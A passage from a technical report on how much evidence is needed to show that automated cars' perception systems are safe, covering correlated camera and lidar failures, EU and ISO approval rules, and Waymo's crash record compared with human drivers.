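| All objects | 53.6% | 39.8% | 31.2% | 21.3% | 0.40 |

Part of the overall ρ of 0.40 arises because distant objects are harder for both sensors to detect. Within 10 metres ρ is only 0.16, lower than for the five views of digits. But a car travelling at 50 km/h needs more than 10 metres to stop, so the less favourable results at longer distances matter too. Even with a ρ of 0.16, redundancy would reduce the test distance only about sixfold, before any corrections.

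The very high miss rates do not mean that a car overlooks half of all traffic, because the test uses single frames and a car has many chances to detect an object as it approaches. An object also counts as missed if the detector finds it but places it too far from its true position. Cameras measure distance poorly, so this rule probably inflates their miss rates. Better detectors would change all the percentages. When Cao and colleagues used a stronger camera detector, fewer objects were missed by both sensors.

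Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accepted that fog, heavy rain and snow disturb both cameras and lidar, but expected the mistakes to differ, with the camera missing objects and the lidar reporting objects that are not there. They therefore thought approximate independence was "still likely to hold". Cao and colleagues counted only missed objects, and found that lidar was more likely to miss an object if the camera had also missed it. However, they did not examine weather, so Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues could still be right about fog and snow.

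*Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?* (2026) tests detectors in simulated weather and scores them from 0 to 100, with deductions for missed objects and false detections. In the heaviest snow, a camera detector fell from 34 to 0 and a lidar detector from 56 to about 1. Detectors that combine both sensors fell from around 70 to below 3. In darkness, the camera detector dropped to 2, but the lidar detector was unaffected and the combined ones still scored at least 60, so redundancy worked there but not in heavy snow. However, whoever programs such a simulation decides how much snow disturbs each sensor, so the result cannot establish how often both fail in real snow.

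### Sensors that depend on each other

A car with two sensors may still have only one perception subsystem. Some designs process each sensor's data in its own network and combine the results afterwards. Others feed all the data into one network, and Gottschalk and colleagues point out that such a network can only be tested as a whole. It may also depend heavily on one sensor. In *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?*, the scores of seven detectors that combine lidar and camera data fell to practically zero when the lidar data disappeared completely, although the cameras still worked. Detectors trained or designed for such losses mostly scored between 33 and 41.

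In *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Tian, Ding and colleagues (2025) found a similar imbalance in Apollo, the driving system of the Chinese company Baidu. They simulated each sensor fault in 100 traffic scenarios and counted safety violations, including collisions, running red lights and blocking other traffic. A camera knocked out of position caused less than one violation on average, while a lidar rotated out of position caused 95. The camera could not make up for the lidar's wrong distances.

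The testers also examined faults that a single event causes in both the camera and the lidar. A bumpy road can shift both sensors, sleet can cover them, and oncoming high beams can dazzle them. More than 60% of the violations found in simulation also occurred with a real vehicle. The experiments show that such shared causes exist, but they don't measure how often these occur in traffic, because the testers searched for faults that would cause problems.

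Calibration and timing errors can make the combination fail even when each sensor works properly. If the camera is 2 degrees out of line with the lidar, it places an object 50 metres away about 1.7 metres to one side. A delay of a tenth of a second shifts the measured position of a car travelling at 50 km/h by 1.4 metres. The two sensors' measurements of one object may then look like two different objects.

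*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) reviewed research on faults in cameras, lidar and radar. It found that earlier work had considered combined faults only marginally and that there was comparatively little research on radar faults. The lack of radar research is a significant gap because radar is probably the best partner for a camera, as it works in the dark and copes well with bad weather.

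Researchers are also still developing ways to measure joint failures in object detection. Older measures count a whole image as a failure if a detector makes one mistake in it. In *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, Nagao and Machida (2026) propose measuring the share of objects that all detectors get wrong, because a later vote cannot correct these errors. So far they have tried this only in a driving simulator.

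None of these studies measures joint failures nearly as precisely as the square-root saving requires. In the recordings that Cao and colleagues used, the camera detector missed about 100,000 objects, and the lidar detector also missed about 58,500 of them. For the full saving, the lidar detector could have missed only one or two of those 100,000.

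## Evidence for approval, before and after release

Gottschalk and colleagues do not want regulators to refuse automated cars until someone has driven the 15 billion kilometres that the direct test requires. They see a use for indirect arguments whose assumptions have been checked, and for ordinary test data that shows one AI system is safer than another. This comparison takes far less data because the tester can compare everyday errors instead of deaths.

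They do object to putting cars on the road without a prior risk assessment and then judging the danger from a large fleet. The 2021 German bill on automated driving worried them for this reason. It covered the equipment a car needs to sense its surroundings but set no minimum performance for the AI that interprets the sensor data. They saw similar problems in other countries and cited a US framework from November 2020.

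In the later MATH+ profile, Gottschalk favoured a middle course in which the operating domain (the conditions in which a car may drive itself) widens gradually under critical testing. Starting small limits the harm. Suppose a car is ten times as deadly as human drivers in Germany, causing one death per 25 million kilometres. A trial fleet covering a million kilometres a year would kill someone about once in 25 years, while one covering a billion would kill 40 people a year. But the small fleet would also provide almost no evidence about deaths, so the decision to widen the domain has to rest on other evidence.

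### What European law requires

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) governs the approval of fully automated vehicles for driving within a predefined area, driving a fixed route between two points, and parking. A vehicle must be free of unreasonable risk, which the regulation defines as a higher overall risk than a manually driven vehicle poses in comparable services and situations. This requirement is slightly weaker than the German ethics commission's demand for less harm, and much weaker than the twentyfold improvement that Gottschalk and his co-authors assumed.

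The manufacturer sets the acceptance criteria, but must consider accident data where they exist, the state of the technology, and the performance of "competently and carefully driven manual vehicles". A careful driver is a stricter benchmark than the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. A stricter criterion also takes more driving to prove directly. If a manufacturer allowed one death in 10 million hours, it would need about 30 million hours without a death to prove at 95% confidence that its system met this limit. At 50 km/h that is 1.5 billion kilometres, twice the distance needed to prove that a system matches German drivers.

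The paper's criticism of the German bill also partly applies to this regulation. The car must "detect and respond appropriately" to other road users, debris, road works and emergency vehicles, but this requirement sets no maximum rate of missed objects. However, the regulation counts missed detections among the hazards the manufacturer must control. The manufacturer must document its test methods, its results and their uncertainty, and the approval authority or its technical service assesses them. The car must also recognise when it reaches the limits of its operating domain, for example in fog or snow, and then stop safely.

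A European Commission amendment (2026) requires manufacturers to make arrangements with the other organisations involved in developing the system, including suppliers where relevant, so that the safety management rules also cover their work. This matters if a carmaker buys its perception system from another company.

### The same formula in an industry standard

ISO 21448 is an international standard for hazards that arise even when nothing in the car is broken, such as when the software misreads a scene. One of its annexes contains the zero-failure formula from the direct test, with the highest acceptable rate of harm in place of p_tol.

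Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, explain the formula with the standard's example, automatic emergency braking. The hazard is a car that brakes for no reason and is hit from behind. The tester divides the total distance driven in a country by its number of rear-end collisions, and the system must not brake needlessly more than once in that distance. The system fails if it brakes needlessly even once during the test. The tester may not then simply extend the drive, because each extension would give a bad system another chance to pass by luck.

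The standard does not prescribe a confidence level. Betschinske and colleagues give the level in its example as 67%, but their statement that 99% confidence requires 4.6 times the distance fits a level of 63%. At 63%, −ln(α) equals 1, so the car only has to drive the average distance between incidents at the acceptable rate. A car with exactly the acceptable rate would pass this test 37% of the time, compared with 5% for the test that Gottschalk and colleagues used.

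For highly automated cars, the formula requires infeasible test distances, as it did in the paper. A draft of another standard, ISO/TS 5083, suggests a simpler rule for cars that drive themselves but keep a person ready to take over. They should undergo about as much road testing as current driver-assistance systems. That amount is affordable, but it does not follow from any safety goal.

Betschinske and colleagues, who worked at TU Darmstadt with funding from the supplier Continental, reviewed ten ways to shorten the test. They rated each by whether the reduction in testing can be calculated, how far it threatens the validity of the result, what is still missing before engineers can use it, and how much a tester must know about the system's internal workings. They acknowledge that the ratings are subjective. None of the ten can fully replace driving on real roads.

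Some of the reductions in required testing come from changing the statistics, and these are mostly illusory. For example, Berk and colleagues' figure of 19.2 million hours for a single sensor would be 30 million under the standard's formula at 95% confidence. They used a Bayesian method, which starts from a prior (an assumption about how likely each error rate is before the test). Their prior gave extra weight to very low rates. With a prior that treats all rates alike, the Bayesian method requires exactly the same test distance as the standard's formula.

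In sequential testing, the tester evaluates the data as they arrive. At 99% confidence, this can be shorter than the fixed test only if the tester accepts a more than 92% chance of failing a car that is better than required.

A larger reduction in testing is possible when few errors are fatal. ISO 21448 breaks the share of errors that are fatal into three fractions: how often an error happens where somebody could be hurt, how often nobody can then prevent the collision, and how often the collision kills. Each fraction needs its own evidence. The fractions can also change with the system, because a car that drives differently gets into different situations.

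Redundancy is another of the ten. ISO 21448 allows a lower test target for each channel if every channel can do the job alone and the channels share no failure modes. If they share some, the statistical model has to account for them. Betschinske and colleagues see no major gap that would keep engineers from using this method. That seems too optimistic, because proving independence from data takes about as much driving as the direct test.

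Under the standard's approach, engineers instead analyse the design for causes that could disable several channels at once. They may well find a shared power supply or shared training data, but the analysis cannot measure how often unforeseen causes will occur. Betschinske and colleagues themselves warn that the analysis requires complete knowledge of the system's internal workings. They also doubt that a fully independent second channel makes economic sense for a function as complex as emergency braking.

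### The record of driverless taxis

Since the paper appeared, driverless taxis have provided direct evidence on a scale that the paper does not discuss. Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles (437 million kilometres) without a human driver by June 2026. Compared with human drivers in the same areas, they had 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death and 82% fewer with any injury.

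The published rates imply three serious crashes, one in Phoenix and two in San Francisco, compared with 58 at the human benchmark rate. Even with a generous allowance for chance in such a small count, the reduction would be about 85%. The comparison includes every crash in which another party hit the taxi, regardless of fault.

Waymo publishes these figures itself. It uses crash reports that US law requires and makes the data available for others to check. A crash counts as serious only if a police report confirms it, and cases without a report remain "unknown". If five of these unknown cases were serious, the reduction would fall from 95% to 86%.

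In *Rise of the machines*, an independent study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) in the United States, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the reports of 736 crashes involving automated cars between 2021 and 2024. They judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police, since human drivers leave many small crashes unreported. Over about 50 million driverless miles, 64 Waymo crashes met this test, or 1.28 per million miles. This was 68% lower than the rate of 4.06 for human drivers (95% confidence interval 60–75%).

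The gap varied between cities. Per mile, the taxis had 76% fewer of these crashes than people did in Phoenix, but only 35% fewer in San Francisco. In Austin they had 3% more, though that figure is based on just two crashes. Judging which crashes people would report is subjective, but Teoh and colleagues counted doubtful cases against the taxis. Their results cover one company and no motorways. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale", but the federal reporting system is not good enough to monitor a large expansion. Companies have to report crashes but not mileage, so nobody can calculate comparable rates for Waymo's competitors.

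These comparisons depend heavily on the benchmark. For San Francisco, Waymo assumes that human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, whereas Teoh and colleagues count 1.27. Waymo corrects for unreported crashes and gives more weight to the parts of the city where its taxis drive most, which are often the most dangerous. Both adjustments are reasonable, but together with differences in area and period they produce a fivefold gap. Waymo's current rate in all its cities is 0.67 injury crashes per million miles. As a rough test, comparing this with the unadjusted human rate of 1.49 from the IIHS study lowers the reduction from 82% to 55%, which is still substantial.

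Empty cars also lower the injury figures. About half the taxis in the IIHS sample had nobody inside, so fewer people could get hurt. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, examined crash reports from all American operators and found that, among crashes above a severity threshold, 28% of driverless crashes involved an injury, compared with 66% of similar human crashes. The share was 44% for occupied driverless cars, so empty cars explain about 42% of the gap. They cannot explain the whole advantage, because airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag deployed in any vehicle.

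### What the taxis show about deaths

Gottschalk and colleagues asked about deaths, for which there is much less evidence. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crash in 50 million driverless miles. Human drivers in the same cities were involved in one fatal crash per 45 million miles. A fleet no safer than these drivers would have about one fatal crash in 50 million miles on average, but would have none about a third of the time.

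Over 271.3 million miles, the same human rate predicts six fatal crashes. Waymo does not list fatal crashes separately, saying it has not yet driven enough miles for a statistically significant result. But its three confirmed serious crashes include any fatal ones, so there were between zero and three. Zero or one would be significant evidence, at the 5% level, that the taxis have fewer fatal crashes than human drivers, but two or three would not.

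The table compares the distance driven so far with the distance a direct test would need if no fatal crash occurred. The last two rows are new calculations from the IIHS data. They count every vehicle involved in a fatal crash, while the German benchmark counts deaths, so the two are only roughly comparable.

| Human benchmark | Goal | Distance needed | Driven by June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All German roads, 2019 | As safe as humans | 749 million km | 58% |
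| All German roads, 2019 | 20 times safer | 15 billion km | 3% |
| Four US cities without motorways, 2021–2024 | As safe as humans | 219 million km | 200% |
| Four US cities without motorways, 2021–2024 | 20 times safer | 4.4 billion km | 10% |

Showing that automated cars match human drivers on fatal crashes takes much less driving on American city streets, because human drivers there have such crashes far more often. The fleet has already driven twice the required distance, so it is feasible to test for deaths directly there, although a fatal crash would increase the distance needed. Showing a twentyfold improvement would still take about ten times the distance driven so far.

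Waymo also combines data from all its software versions, because splitting the data would leave too few crashes in each group. On Koopman's strict view, many of those miles are weak evidence about the version now on the road. The results also may not apply in other places, because the figures exclude motorways and none of the cities has much snow, which disabled cameras and lidar together in simulation.

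Crash records are also a poor measure of perception by itself. A taxi may fail to detect a pedestrian but avoid a collision because the pedestrian steps back, or it may detect everything and still make the wrong manoeuvre. Staff can also help remotely when a car faces an unusual situation. The safety of the whole service probably matters most to a passenger or a regulator, but an engineer who wants to replace the perception system cannot tell from the crash rate how good the old one was.

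The most important difference is when the evidence becomes available. Waymo's cars covered only 74,000 driverless miles in 2020, the year it opened its driverless service to the public, so the evidence from 271 million miles could not have informed the decision to release them. Waymo bases each release on a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk, and uses the crash statistics to check that argument afterwards.

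Waymo's gradual expansion resembles what Gottschalk recommends, and it seems to have worked. But judging this approach only by Waymo's success would be misleading. An Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in 2018, and in 2023 a driverless Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Both companies' programmes shut down. In each case the public bore the risk before anyone had the data to measure it.

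### Synthetic data and automatic labels

Gottschalk and colleagues name two further routes to evidence before release. The first is synthetic data. A driving simulator can produce any number of correctly labelled images without human labelling. Simulated streets look different from real ones, but a generative adversarial network can learn to make the images more realistic. In such a network, one part produces images and another is trained to distinguish them from real photographs. Mathematical results, some by Gottschalk and Rottmann, show that the learned conversion approaches the true one as the data and the networks grow.

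The test is valid only if perception fails as often on the synthetic images as it would on the road. The simulator must therefore produce realistic images and also contain the right objects, weather and events in the right proportions. Gottschalk and colleagues mention the limited number of digital objects and variety of surroundings as open problems. They add that training may not find the ideal network that the theory assumes.

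In 2025, Betschinske and colleagues judged that virtual road testing was not yet ready to replace testing on real roads. EU law already accepts simulation as part of the evidence, but the manufacturer must show that its simulation tools are credible.

The second route is to have one or more stronger networks label real recordings. People still label a sample by hand, and the tester uses it to learn how well disagreements between the networks predict actual errors.

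Shared errors are again the weak point, because the test records a correct answer when both networks overlook the same pedestrian. If the networks' errors overlapped as much as those of the paper's letter classifiers, the test would miss about 62% of the errors. A hand-labelled sample can correct for this when errors are common, but for errors as rare as fatal ones, the sample would have to be enormous, for the same reason that proving independence takes so much data.

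Jang's recent study gives an example of how such a labeller can go wrong, although with crash reports instead of images. A language model used the operators' descriptions to label details such as airbag deployment and which vehicle had struck the other. Its airbag labels matched the official data 95% of the time, but it identified only seven of the 26 crashes in which the automated car was the striking vehicle. Its instructions were to go by the points of contact alone, yet its labels tended to reflect the point of view of the operators, who had written the descriptions. Jang discovered the error only because the official data recorded where the vehicles had touched.
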